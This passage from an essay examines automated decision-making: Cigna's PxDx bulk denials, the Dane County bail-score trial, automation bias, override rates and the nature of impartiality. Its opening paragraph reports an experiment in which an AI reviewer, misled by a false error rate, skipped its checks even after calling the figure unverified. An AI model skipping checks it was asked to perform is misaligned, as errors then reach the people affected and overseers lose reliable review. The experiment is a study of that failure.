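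In the reviewer's prompt, each lookup counted as three minutes lost and each escaped error as ten hours. On those figures, a full check saves time overall only if more than 4.5 per cent of drafts are wrong, so skipping it was reasonable for a reviewer that believed the false error rate of 3 per cent. Warning the reviewer to treat that rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of the 40 reviews with the warning, it called the figure unverified and then checked nothing. But whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed the planted error, it corrected the error. In Bartolucci and Vivo's terms, a false track record lowers the reviewer's estimate of risk below the threshold for checking, so the reviewer skips checks on drafts that need them.

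### Cigna's bulk denials

The American health insurer Cigna uses a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, to review claims for routine tests and treatments. The software checks whether the patient's diagnosis is on a list of those for which Cigna considers the procedure necessary. If it isn't, the software sends the claim to one of the company's doctors for denial. According to ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), internal documents showed that the doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours altogether. A former Cigna doctor said that signing off 50 denials took ten seconds.

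In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a filing in a lawsuit by patients, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says that its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) mentions the figure only as the patients' allegation. The court also found no real dispute that PxDx had never reviewed the claims of three of the six patients.

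Even if the average is right, it does not show whether anyone deliberated. A doctor could study the coverage policy once, decide that a test is unnecessary for a given diagnosis, and apply that decision to 50 identical claims in a few seconds. English law would allow an official to work this way under *British Oxygen*, provided she listened to anyone with something new to say. At Cigna, though, anything new would be in the patient's file, and former employees told ProPublica that the doctors never saw it.

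Patients can supply the missing facts on appeal. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a physician. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test. Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5 per cent of patients would appeal a PxDx denial.

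Before PxDx, Cigna often paid small claims without review because reviewing them cost more than paying them. Once a refusal cost almost nothing, the company could refuse claims it had previously let through. In 2014 it added a nerve test to the list after estimating that this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million. Some of those denials may have been correct, since an insurer that pays every claim also pays for useless tests. But patients lost a protection that had come from the expense of review rather than from any rule.

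Cigna also measured its doctors' speed, using monthly scorecards that showed how many PxDx cases each had cleared, according to ProPublica. Dr. Debby Day, who worked in a separate part of the business that approves treatment in advance, says her managers told her in 2020 to work faster or risk dismissal (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024, *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients’ Cases Too Quickly*). She had been correcting mistakes in the files, including one that named a mother as the patient instead of her newborn baby. Without that correction, Cigna would almost certainly have refused the baby's epilepsy evaluation.

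The lawsuit continues on narrower grounds. The court dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits but let some patients argue that Cigna breached its duties to them. Courthouse News reports that the judge relied on Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care. Some patients can also argue that the process broke California's unfair competition law. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the patients have asked the court to let them sue on behalf of three million members.

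### The case for speed

Delay is itself a harm, and often an injustice. If the gardener's bank takes until September to approve her loan, she misses the season when the van would have paid for itself. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people a right to have EU institutions handle their affairs "impartially, fairly and within a reasonable time". For the same reason, some laws set deadlines for removing illegal posts.

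David Autor and colleagues measured the harm caused by delay in *Does Delay Cause Decay?* (2015), a study of Americans who applied for disability benefits. Applicants were in effect randomly assigned to faster and slower examiners. Those who waited longer were less likely to work, and earned less, for several years after applying, presumably because it is hard to return to work after a long absence. Delay can harm an applicant even if the examiner eventually makes the right decision.

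Insisting on a proper review for every case can also produce very long waits. If the office with 20 reviewers kept to five minutes per draft while 10,000 drafts arrived every day, its backlog would grow by 8,560 a day. After 20 working days, a new applicant would have about 119 working days of cases ahead of her. Long queues lead managers to set higher targets and, in Bartolucci and Vivo's model, make reviewers check less. So an office that cares about deliberation has a good reason to clear its backlog.

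Naito would limit the workload entering review and make submissions above the limit wait, arguing that a right to submit is not a right to immediate processing. That seems reasonable for a company that files hundreds of AI-drafted patent applications, but much less so for someone who needs money for rent. According to The Hamilton Project (2023), Frakes and Wasserman have proposed giving patent examiners more time while limiting repeat applications, which add to the backlog. This reduces volume and lengthens review at the same time, and most of the burden falls on people who have already had one decision.

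Another option is to speed up approvals but not refusals. Cigna says that it built PxDx to speed up payment by approving correctly coded claims automatically, and few patients would object to that. An office can let software approve the clear cases at once and have its reviewers spend their time on possible refusals. This works when a wrong approval costs little or can be reversed, as with a $350 blood test, but it works badly for patents, because a wrong grant lets the owner demand licence fees from competitors who had no part in the decision.

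### Where the saved time goes

As with the loan officer's summarising tool, managers can use the saved time for hard cases or for a higher quota. Suppose a tool cuts the review of easy cases from five minutes to two, and 80 per cent of the 1,440 daily cases are easy. The 20 reviewers save 3,456 minutes a day. If the office still takes 1,440 cases, reviewers can spend 17 minutes instead of five on each of the 288 hard ones. If managers keep hard cases at five minutes, the office can decide 2,769 cases a day, or dismiss nine reviewers and still decide 1,440.

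The saved time is most likely to go to hard cases when the number of cases is stable, when managers do not judge reviewers by how many they close, and when the office bears the consequences of its own mistakes. Cigna's doctors worked under nearly the opposite conditions, since they were scored on speed and few appeals were expected. Where anyone can submit a case, new submissions may use up the saved time without any decision by a manager.

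When software settles the easy cases, an office can check whether reviewers spend the time saved on the hard ones by recording how long they take on each remaining case. These cases are harder on average, so the average time per case should rise. If it stays the same or falls, the tool has not given reviewers more time for the hard cases.

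## Independent judgement: what people do with a machine's recommendation

Even a reviewer with plenty of time has to decide how much weight to give the software's recommendation. Automation bias means following a system's output when available evidence shows it is wrong. In a weak form, the loan officer sees "refuse" on his screen and never opens the gardener's bank statements. In a strong form, he reads them, notices the nine years of punctual rent and refuses anyway, because he assumes the software's judgement is better than his own.

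In a simulated flight task reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse at monitoring than participants with no aid. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to flag, and they followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and instruments that were always right.

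Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, rejecting a system's output even where following it would give better decisions. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people were less willing to rely on an algorithm after watching it make forecasts, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that laypeople gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. Experienced forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, and their accuracy suffered. A bank therefore can't use experiments on the general public to predict which mistake its loan officers will make.

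Selective adherence means following a system's advice mainly when it agrees with what one already believed. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for it, and for automation bias, in three Dutch experiments (*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, 2023). In the first, 605 participants saw a prediction alongside warning signs from other sources, and they did not follow it more when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In the second, 904 participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the group of the person being assessed, and the source of the advice again made no difference.

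The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the civil servants were alert to discrimination because of the recent childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm. This explanation is plausible but untested, and officials may also be more careful in a survey than at work. The experiments also compared the algorithm with a human expert, so they would not detect automation bias in someone who defers too much to both.

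Selective adherence is the hardest of these mistakes to find in an office's records. A loan officer who accepts every refusal the system recommends for applicants from one neighbourhood, but overrides half of those for another, may still have an ordinary overall override rate.

### A randomised trial in Dane County

Much of the best evidence on real decisions comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, which tested a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) on people who had just been arrested. The PSA uses a person's criminal history, current charge and age, but not race or gender. It scores the person's risk of missing a court date and of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and adds a flag if the risk of violence is high. A fixed formula then combines the scores with local policy to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, which means release on a signed promise to return.

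In the trial described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived. The judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the supporting history only for even-numbered cases. In every case she had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and the lawyers sometimes told her about the person's job, family or record. She therefore usually had more information than the formula used.

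The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases from the first part of the trial, using only each person's first arrest. The table compares the judge's decisions with the PSA's recommendations, which the county calculated whether or not the judge saw them.

| | Score not shown (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
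|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| PSA cash bail, judge signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| PSA signature bond, judge cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Showing the judge the PSA score raised agreement with its recommendations by about 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. The judge made the recommended decision in 69.9 per cent of cases without seeing the score, so the rest of the agreement did not come from following it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who received the recommendations followed them 70 per cent of the time, but that figure is for the cases in which the judge had no score.

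The 69.9 per cent agreement rate overstates how similar the judge's decisions were to the formula's recommendations. The judge usually chose a signature bond and the formula usually recommended one, so they would have agreed about 57 per cent of the time by chance. The proportion of people who had to post cash bail was 25.2 per cent without the score and 25.6 per cent with it, so the score seems to have affected which people had to post it more than how many.

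A risk score can tip a decision without replacing the decision-maker's own judgement. In a hearing reported by PBS Wisconsin, a man with three pending misdemeanour cases had missed a court date. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash and the defence a signature bond. The official deciding the case called it "a close call", then ordered a signature bond and said he would go along with the score from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Using a score to settle a close call is not automation bias, because the other evidence does not clearly favour either outcome.

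### Measuring mistakes that nobody can see

To find out whether the score improved decisions, researchers need to know what each person would have done on a signature bond. They cannot observe this when the judge imposed cash bail. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes researchers can observe. For the same reason, the gardener's bank hardly ever learns that it has refused a good borrower.

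Suppose we count cash bail as a mistake when the person would have committed no new crime on a signature bond. That is a false positive, and nobody can count these directly. A true negative is a signature bond for someone who then commits no new crime, and the court can count those. Together, the two categories contain everyone who would have behaved well on a signature bond. Because the county allocated the scores in effect at random, that group should make up the same share of cases with and without the score, apart from chance. So if FP and TN are the shares of false positives and true negatives,

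FP₁ − FP₀ = TN₀ − TN₁

where 1 means that the judge saw the score and 0 that she did not. Researchers cannot find the number of false positives in either group, but they can find the difference between the groups.

In the early counts from Imai and colleagues, 494 of 943 people (52.4 per cent) received a signature bond and committed no new crime without the score. With the score, 503 of 948 (53.1 per cent) did, so false positives fell by about 0.7 percentage points. False negatives, the share who received a signature bond and did commit a new crime, fell from 22.4 to 21.3 per cent. Mistakes fell by about 1.7 points in total, which is too small a change to distinguish from chance.

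Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data and a more refined estimate, and also found no significant change in misclassification for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. In a separate analysis, they found no clear sign that the judge departed from the PSA in the right cases.

The method depends on two assumptions besides random allocation. First, showing the judge the score must affect what happens later only through her decision. This would fail if she told people they were high risk and they behaved differently as a result. Second, the scores in earlier cases must not affect her decisions in later ones. Using only first arrests helps with this, but a judge who saw the PSA in half her cases could have learned how it works and applied the same reasoning in the other half. That would make the score look less influential than it was.

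### What the formula would have done alone

No group in the trial had its cases decided by the PSA alone, but researchers could still compare the PSA's recommendations with the judge's decisions. Where the two agreed, both were right or both were wrong. Where the judge gave a signature bond and the PSA recommended cash bail, researchers could see how the person behaved. Outcomes were missing only where the judge imposed cash bail and the PSA recommended a signature bond, which happened in 89 of the 943 cases where the judge was not shown the score. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the best and worst results possible given these missing outcomes.

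Even under the assumptions most favourable to it, the PSA produced substantially more false positives than the judge, while the difference in false negatives was generally not significant. In the peer-reviewed version of the paper, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), Ben-Michael and colleagues also found significantly more misclassification by the PSA among non-white arrestees when the outcome was a new crime.

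Whether the judge did better than the PSA overall depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For new crimes, the results favour the judge if unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond for someone who reoffends. Below that ratio, they are inconclusive. For violent crimes, the results in the 2024 version favour the judge even if unnecessary cash bail is only 0.35 times as bad. The PSA was not clearly better at any ratio from 0.01 to 100.

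Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open-source language model that is now old, and asked it to decide. Its decisions were also harsher than the judge's, with more unnecessary cash bail. But neither Llama 3 nor the PSA had the police account or the lawyers' arguments, so the comparison does not show how well they would have done with the judge's information.

They then searched for a rule that would show the judge the score only when it helped. The best one they found showed it only for people with the violence flag and fairly high scores for both other risks. For new crimes, this rule reduced misclassification by only one percentage point compared with never showing the score.

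### The final results

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarised the trial's final results for the county in January 2024. The score moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of a new crime, 45 per cent received a signature bond when the score was available, compared with 58 per cent when it was not. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

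Outcomes did not change. New crimes occurred in 28 per cent of cases with the score and 27 per cent without it, and Griffin and colleagues found no significant difference in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. The 2025 misclassification study still used the interim data, which covered about 40 per cent of the trial's cases.

Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call their best guesses. The PSA may be poor at separating risky people from safe ones in Dane County, since people with high scores for missing court were only modestly more likely to miss it. Bail may also do little to change behaviour. They estimate that only about 5 per cent of those arrested would misbehave under one bail decision but not under another.

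If that estimate is right, it also makes the earlier analyses' measure of mistakes less reliable. Those analyses count cash bail as correct whenever the person would have offended on a signature bond, even if they would also have offended after posting cash. Better predictions would then improve the measured accuracy of bail decisions without preventing much crime.

The number of people who made the decisions is also unclear. Ben-Michael and colleagues refer to "the same human judge" with and without the score, while Griffin and colleagues refer to "Commissioners", the county officials who handle first hearings, without saying how many there were. With only a few decision-makers in one county, even 1,891 cases are weak evidence of how judges elsewhere would use a score.

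### Why simulations promise more than trials deliver

Algorithms look far more useful in the bail simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, where a model that copied judges did better than the judges. The researchers also trained a machine-learning model to predict how defendants would behave after release. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, using its predictions to decide who went to jail could have reduced crime by up to 24.7 per cent or the number of people jailed by up to 41.9 per cent, and also reduced racial disparities.

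Kleinberg and colleagues had to deal with selective labels without a randomised score. The courts they studied assigned cases to judges at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The extra people whom lenient judges released showed how some of those jailed by strict judges would have behaved. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, Kleinberg and colleagues tried several assumptions about what they would have done if released.

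The judges in that study tended to put too much weight on the current charge, releasing high-risk people who faced a minor charge and jailing low-risk people who faced a serious one. Stricter judges jailed additional people from across the whole range of risk, rather than just the next most dangerous defendants. Rambachan reanalysed the data and estimated that at least 20 per cent of the judges made systematic mistakes in prediction. He found clear gains from letting a model decide the cases where judges made such mistakes, but the result of replacing judges in every case depended on how one weighs crime against detention.

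These findings do not contradict the Dane County trial, because the two studies tested different things. Kleinberg and colleagues replaced the judge with a complex model, whereas the Dane County trial gave the judge a simple points score and let her ignore it. Suppose the better model would correct 100 of a judge's decisions, but she accepts its advice in only 30 of those cases and makes 20 new mistakes by following it in others. The net gain is then 10 correct decisions instead of 100. A simulation that removes the judge cannot measure how often she would reject good advice or follow bad advice.

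### When overriding helps

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its bail recommendations, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm. An average across all judges would hide this difference. Banning overrides would prevent the mistakes most judges make, but it would also prevent the best judges from improving on the algorithm.

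To find out what the better judges did differently, Angelova and colleagues used case reports to collect facts the algorithm did not have. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the better judges were significantly less likely to release people when there were aggravating circumstances or charges of violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, although this does little to predict whether someone will misbehave. Both groups used information beyond the algorithm's inputs, but the better judges seem to have chosen more relevant facts. The comparison is only suggestive because the sample included just 62 judges.

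People sometimes override a machine's recommendation for reasons other than making a better prediction. Since 2003 Virginia has used a risk score to recommend that some low-risk offenders avoid prison. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores (*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, 2024). But they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, partly because judges often showed leniency to young offenders, whom the score rated as high risk. Many judges think that a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old who commits the same crime. A judge who overrides the score for that reason may still predict reoffending just as well as the software.

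That defence applies to only some overrides. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that marital status and employment also predicted more lenient departures from Virginia's recommendations, while Black defendants received longer sentences than the recommendations implied. Bias among the judges could explain the racial difference. So officials who are free to depart from a score can act on legitimate reasons that the software leaves out, but also on illegitimate ones.

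Stevenson and Doleac also found that Virginia's judges used the score less as time went on. People who worry about automation bias often expect officials to rely on a tool more as they get used to it. The judges may have found the score uninformative or at odds with their views on youth, or they may have lost interest. An evaluation in a tool's first year could therefore overstate its lasting effect.

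Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence from courts does not suggest over-reliance. That evidence counts against the idea that judges routinely copy a score. Other studies also found small effects. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an experiment in which participants changed their predictions after algorithmic advice in only 7 per cent of cases. A review of 22 observational studies linked risk tools to small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

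Still, a small average effect does not rule out automation bias, because the bias would appear when the recommendation is wrong, and those cases may be a small part of the total. Judges also work under unusual conditions. They hold a hearing, two lawyers argue in front of them, and few managers can tell them to close cases faster. None of these conditions applied to the Australian staff who processed Robodebt notices.

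### Do people and AI decide better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone looked beyond the courts in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was modest, about 0.23 standard deviations. It appeared in tasks where people chose between options, while tasks that involved creating something, such as writing text, showed signs of a gain.

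The research covered in Neuroscience News' *When Human-AI Teams Thrive and When They Don't* mainly compared human-AI teams with whichever partner did better alone, which was sometimes the human. A summary in the article therefore oversimplifies when it says that AI alone was more effective than the teams at decision-making. Adding the AI tended to help when people were better than it on their own, while adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better. A plausible reason is that someone who is good at a task can also recognise bad advice about it.

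The experiments mostly used systems that are now out of date, so the average is weak evidence about current models. If the pattern holds, though, human review will reduce accuracy more as models improve, because the AI will outperform the person in more tasks. An office might still want a person to decide, for instance so that they can consider a fact outside the system's inputs, but it could not assume that this also makes decisions more accurate.

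Later work suggests that the design of the experiments matters. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) emphasises outcome feedback, which means telling people the correct answer after each case. This helps them learn how accurate they and the AI are, and how to combine their own judgement with the AI's. Similarly, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that laypeople predicting reoffending did relatively well in a study that gave them immediate feedback, and considerably worse in studies that did not.

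Real officials rarely get such feedback. Because of selective labels, the feedback a judge does get is mostly about decisions that were too lenient. Over time, this could lead her to distrust recommendations to release someone more than recommendations to demand bail, even if both are equally reliable.

### Why override rates mislead

Governments sometimes point to the official's power to override as proof that software does not decide. In three European systems, officials have seldom used it:

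- In Poland, advisers changed the category that the algorithm had assigned to a jobseeker in fewer than 1 per cent of cases, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015).
- In Spain, police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. They kept its risk level about 95 per cent of the time, according to the campaign group Eticas in its *External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022).
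- In Catalonia, prison staff use RisCanvi to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. They disagreed with it in about 3 per cent of cases, according to a 2021 report by the research group AlgorithmWatch.

In Dane County, by comparison, the judge departed from the PSA in 24.5 per cent of the cases in which she saw it.

These rates do not measure the same thing. Spanish officers can raise VioGén's risk level but not lower it, so their rate leaves out every case in which an officer thought the level was too high. Polish advisers had little time, and some had orders not to override the software, so their rate partly measures what their managers would allow. An official who enters the answers herself could also change them until the software gives the category she wants, and the record would then show that she agreed with the software.

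Even a perfectly measured rate would not show whether officials judge well. Suppose a tool recommends one of two decisions in each of 1,000 cases and is wrong in 100 of them. If an official overrides k recommendations, and the tool was wrong in a share q of those, the number of mistakes changes by

k(1 − 2q)

If 100 of a system's 1,000 recommendations are wrong, an official who overrides 50, 45 of them wrong, reduces the number of mistakes to 60. A colleague who overrides 50 at random will correct about five mistakes and add about 45, for a total of about 140. Both have an override rate of 5 per cent. A third official who confirms everything leaves 100 mistakes, fewer than the colleague who overrides at random.

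Overriding reduces the number of mistakes only if the tool was wrong in more than half of the overridden cases, which is a demanding standard when the tool is usually right. A smaller share is enough to justify overriding if it avoids the more serious of the two possible mistakes. An officer who raises VioGén's risk level for ten women may be wrong about eight of them and still have good reason to do it, if unnecessary protection does far less harm than leaving someone in danger.

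A low override rate can mean that the tool is accurate, that officials would have made the same decisions anyway, or that they have stopped checking its recommendations. A high rate can mean that they have useful information, that they distrust software, or that they are following their prejudices. To separate these explanations, an office could withhold the recommendation in a random sample of cases, as Dane County did. If officials agree with the recommendation 95 per cent of the time when they see it and 94 per cent when they don't, they are hardly deferring to it. If agreement falls to 60 per cent without seeing it, the tool is changing many of their decisions, and the office has to find out whether those changes are improvements.

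## Impartiality: what it requires and how it differs from accuracy and consistency

A tool can make officials' decisions more accurate without making them more impartial. To be impartial, an official must have no stake in the result, must not have prejudged the case, and must treat like cases alike.

The law on impartiality covers both stakes in the outcome and prejudgement. *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), a lecture by a UK Supreme Court judge, describes bias in administrative law as having a stake in the outcome. For example, a loan officer has a stake when his brother applies for a loan. In *Morice v. France* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights set out two tests for the impartiality of courts. The subjective test is whether a particular judge held any personal prejudice. The objective test is whether the tribunal, including its composition, offers enough guarantees to exclude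 legitimate doubt about its impartiality. A judge can therefore fail the objective test even if nobody can show that she was prejudiced.

The philosopher Bernard Gert denies that impartiality requires treating like cases alike. In *Impartiality*, Gert (2005) imagines a baseball umpire who resents how little people appreciate umpires. He changes the strike zone, the area in which a pitch counts as a strike, every three innings, without caring which team benefits. Gert calls him a bad umpire but an impartial one. On his definition, a person is impartial towards a group in some respect if her actions in that respect are not influenced by which members gain or lose.

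Public officials should treat like cases alike, although failing to do so is not always favouritism. Gert is right that the inconsistent umpire in his example favours nobody. But if an officer grants one asylum claim and refuses an identical one the next day, the second applicant has a complaint even if the officer had nothing against her. Gert also accepts that people will suspect an inconsistent umpire of taking sides.

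Peter Westen argued in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982) that people are alike only by some standard, which the principle of treating like cases alike does not supply. The gardener and an office clerk might earn the same in a year. They are alike if the bank is assessing who can repay over three years, but not if it is assessing who can pay in January.

### Accuracy, consistency and equal outcomes

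If a loan officer approves his brother's application without reading it, and the brother repays every instalment, the decision was accurate but partial. A bank that drew lots among applicants would be impartial, but it would lend to many people who could not repay. An impartial method can also be the wrong one. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002), a parent promises an heirloom to one of two sons, then tosses a coin to decide who gets it. The toss is impartial, but the parent should have kept the promise.

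Consistency is no guarantee either. An officer who approves every member of his golf club and refuses everyone else is perfectly consistent.

Impartiality also differs from equal outcomes between groups. A bank could approve 60 per cent of men and 60 per cent of women while favouring the manager's friends in both groups. It could also approve the two groups at different rates without being partial, because one has more debt. Unequal outcomes are a good reason to look for partiality, but they do not prove it. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls equal rates of classification "statistical parity". She thinks it suits hiring and university admissions, where the law may call for proportional selection, but finds it hard to justify when predicting reoffending.

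### One unfair rule for everybody

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) uses a hiring example to show how bias can enter through the choice of what to predict. An employer wants software that finds good employees, and counts people as good if they are rarely late. Suppose poorer people live further from work, and delayed buses make them late more often. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average, the software will rate them lower even when they do better work.

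The philosopher Brad Hooker, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, separates applying a rule impartially from assessing its content impartially. On his account, someone fails to apply a rule impartially only if partiality sometimes guides her in ways that conflict with the distinctions the rule makes. The hiring software passes that test because it applies the same rule to everyone. The rule itself is harder to defend, because it gives two equally good workers different scores when one has a longer bus ride.

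In the 1980s a British medical school built a program to sort applications, modelled on its past admissions. Zuiderveen Borgesius recounts that the program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, apparently because the earlier selectors had done so. Even an unprejudiced clerk would have perpetuated the selectors' prejudice by running the program.

### Erratic judges and biased ones

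Suppose the right sentence for an offence is 24 months. One judge always gives 30. Another gives 12 or 36 with equal probability, so his average is exactly right. Anyone who compared only averages would call the first judge harsh and the second fair. Statisticians combine the two kinds of error like this:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a judge's average decision and the right answer, and variance is the average squared distance of his decisions from their own average. Adding squared bias to variance gives the harsh judge a score of 6² + 0 = 36 and the erratic judge a score of 0 + 12² = 144. Defendants serve their own sentences rather than the average, so the erratic judge's correct average does not help the person he sentences to 36 months.

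The two faults need different remedies. If four equally erratic judges sentenced independently and the court used their average, the variance would fall to 144/4 = 36. Averaging wouldn't help if all four judges added six months, but a court that knew about this bias could correct it by subtracting six months. It couldn't correct an erratic judge's sentences without knowing his error in each case.

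The erratic judge is impartial in Gert's sense if nothing about the defendants affects the sentences he gives. His erratic sentencing would also make favouritism hard to detect, because a sentence given out of dislike would look like another odd result.

In real courts, much of the variation is between judges. Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag studied American asylum decisions in *Refugee Roulette* (2007). In the Miami immigration court, Colombian applicants had a 5 per cent chance of success with one judge and an 88 per cent chance with another. Clerks generally assigned cases at random, so differences between the claims are very unlikely to explain a gap that large. Across the country, applicants had a 44 per cent better chance with a female judge than with a male one.

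Both Miami judges may still have been impartial, each applying his or her own standard to everyone. Gert points out that impartial people can disagree because they rank harms differently; otherwise, every split decision of the US Supreme Court would prove that at least one justice was partial. But the Miami court as a whole treated similar claims very differently.

An applicant's chances may also depend partly on how the judge decided the previous case. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite evidence that one decision can make the opposite decision more likely in the next case. This suggests that judges sometimes commit the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one result makes the other more likely to come next.

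### One model for every lender

Suppose ten lenders each wrongly refuse 10 per cent of good borrowers. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all ten refuse a good borrower is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If all ten use the same model, the chance is 10 per cent. Each lender's error rate is the same in both cases, so an audit of one lender would not reveal the difference.

Real lenders fall somewhere between these extremes. Buying models from different companies may not help much if the companies trained them on the same credit records, because the models can pick up the same accidental patterns. For example, a few past borrowers from one small college might all have defaulted, and every model might then give lower scores to its graduates.

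None of these lenders has to be partial. A single lender with a silly rule does limited harm, because the borrower can apply to another. Arguably she has no complaint, since a lender that turns away good customers mainly reduces its own profits. But when every lender has the same rule, she may lose the chance to buy a home or start a business. Harm that serious needs a justification, and an accident in the data doesn't provide one. Even an accurate model may need a better justification than the lenders' profits if it shuts someone out of credit altogether.

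Developers can often build several models that are about equally accurate overall but wrong about different people. One remedy, proposed by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in 2017, is for an institution to keep a set of such models and pick one at random for each decision. A good borrower whom one model rejects would then probably succeed with another lender, with little loss of accuracy. But two identical applicants could get different answers from the same bank on the same day. That seems acceptable in lending, where people can apply elsewhere, but much less so in asylum decisions, where one unlucky draw could send someone back to danger.

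### The argument that a machine has no interests

People who expect software to be impartial usually have something like this argument in mind:

1. A decision is partial if a stake, an attachment or a prejudice influences it.
2. Software gains nothing from its decisions, has no friends and holds no grudges.
3. It applies the same calculation to every case.
4. Therefore its decisions are impartial.

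Sales argues cautiously that humans are liable to decide on a whim, perhaps without knowing it, and that automated systems can avoid this as long as programmers or distorted data have not introduced bias. A philosophical precedent is Roderick Firth's "ideal observer" (1952), an imaginary judge of moral questions who has no particular interests and no emotions. Critics cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubt that anyone should trust the moral judgement of such an observer, who sounds indifferent as well as impartial.

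The argument overlooks the people who choose what the software predicts and where the cut-offs lie. Suppose the gardener's bank earns G if a borrower repays and loses L if she defaults. It makes money on average by lending to anyone whose probability of default is below

G / (G + L)

With a profit of 600 euros and a loss of 5,400, the cut-off is 10 per cent, so the gardener's estimated risk of 11 per cent is too high. Suppose that a wrongful refusal also costs a good borrower 1,200 euros in lost work. If the bank counted that loss as equal to its own, the cut-off would be (600 + 1,200) / (600 + 1,200 + 5,400), or 25 per cent, and the gardener would get the loan. The software's risk estimate is the same in both cases, and the result depends on whose losses the bank chooses to count.

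Gert defines impartiality in relation to a particular group, so the bank's software can be impartial between applicants while favouring the bank's interests over theirs. Few people object to that in a business, which is openly a party to the deal. It is more troubling in a welfare office that has orders to recover money, because claimants are entitled to a decision-maker with no stake in the outcome.

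Cut-offs reflect values even where nobody makes a profit. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as harmful as wrongly labelling someone high-risk. If the ratio is k, a court minimises the total harm by flagging everyone whose risk is above 1/(1 + k). This threshold is about 28 per cent for a ratio of 2.6 and 6 per cent for a ratio of 15. A defendant with a 20 per cent risk is therefore high-risk if the ratio is 15 but not if it is 2.6.

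Incomplete records can also have the effect of a prejudgement. Suppose 30 per cent of people released in each of two districts reoffend, but the police catch 60 per cent of the reoffenders in one district and 30 per cent in the other. The records will show reoffending rates of 18 and 9 per cent. A model that predicts the records perfectly will rate people from the first district as twice as risky, although they reoffend at the same rate. If the police then use the model's ratings to decide where to patrol, the gap in the records may grow. Records can miss a large share of crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that the police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes in 2015.

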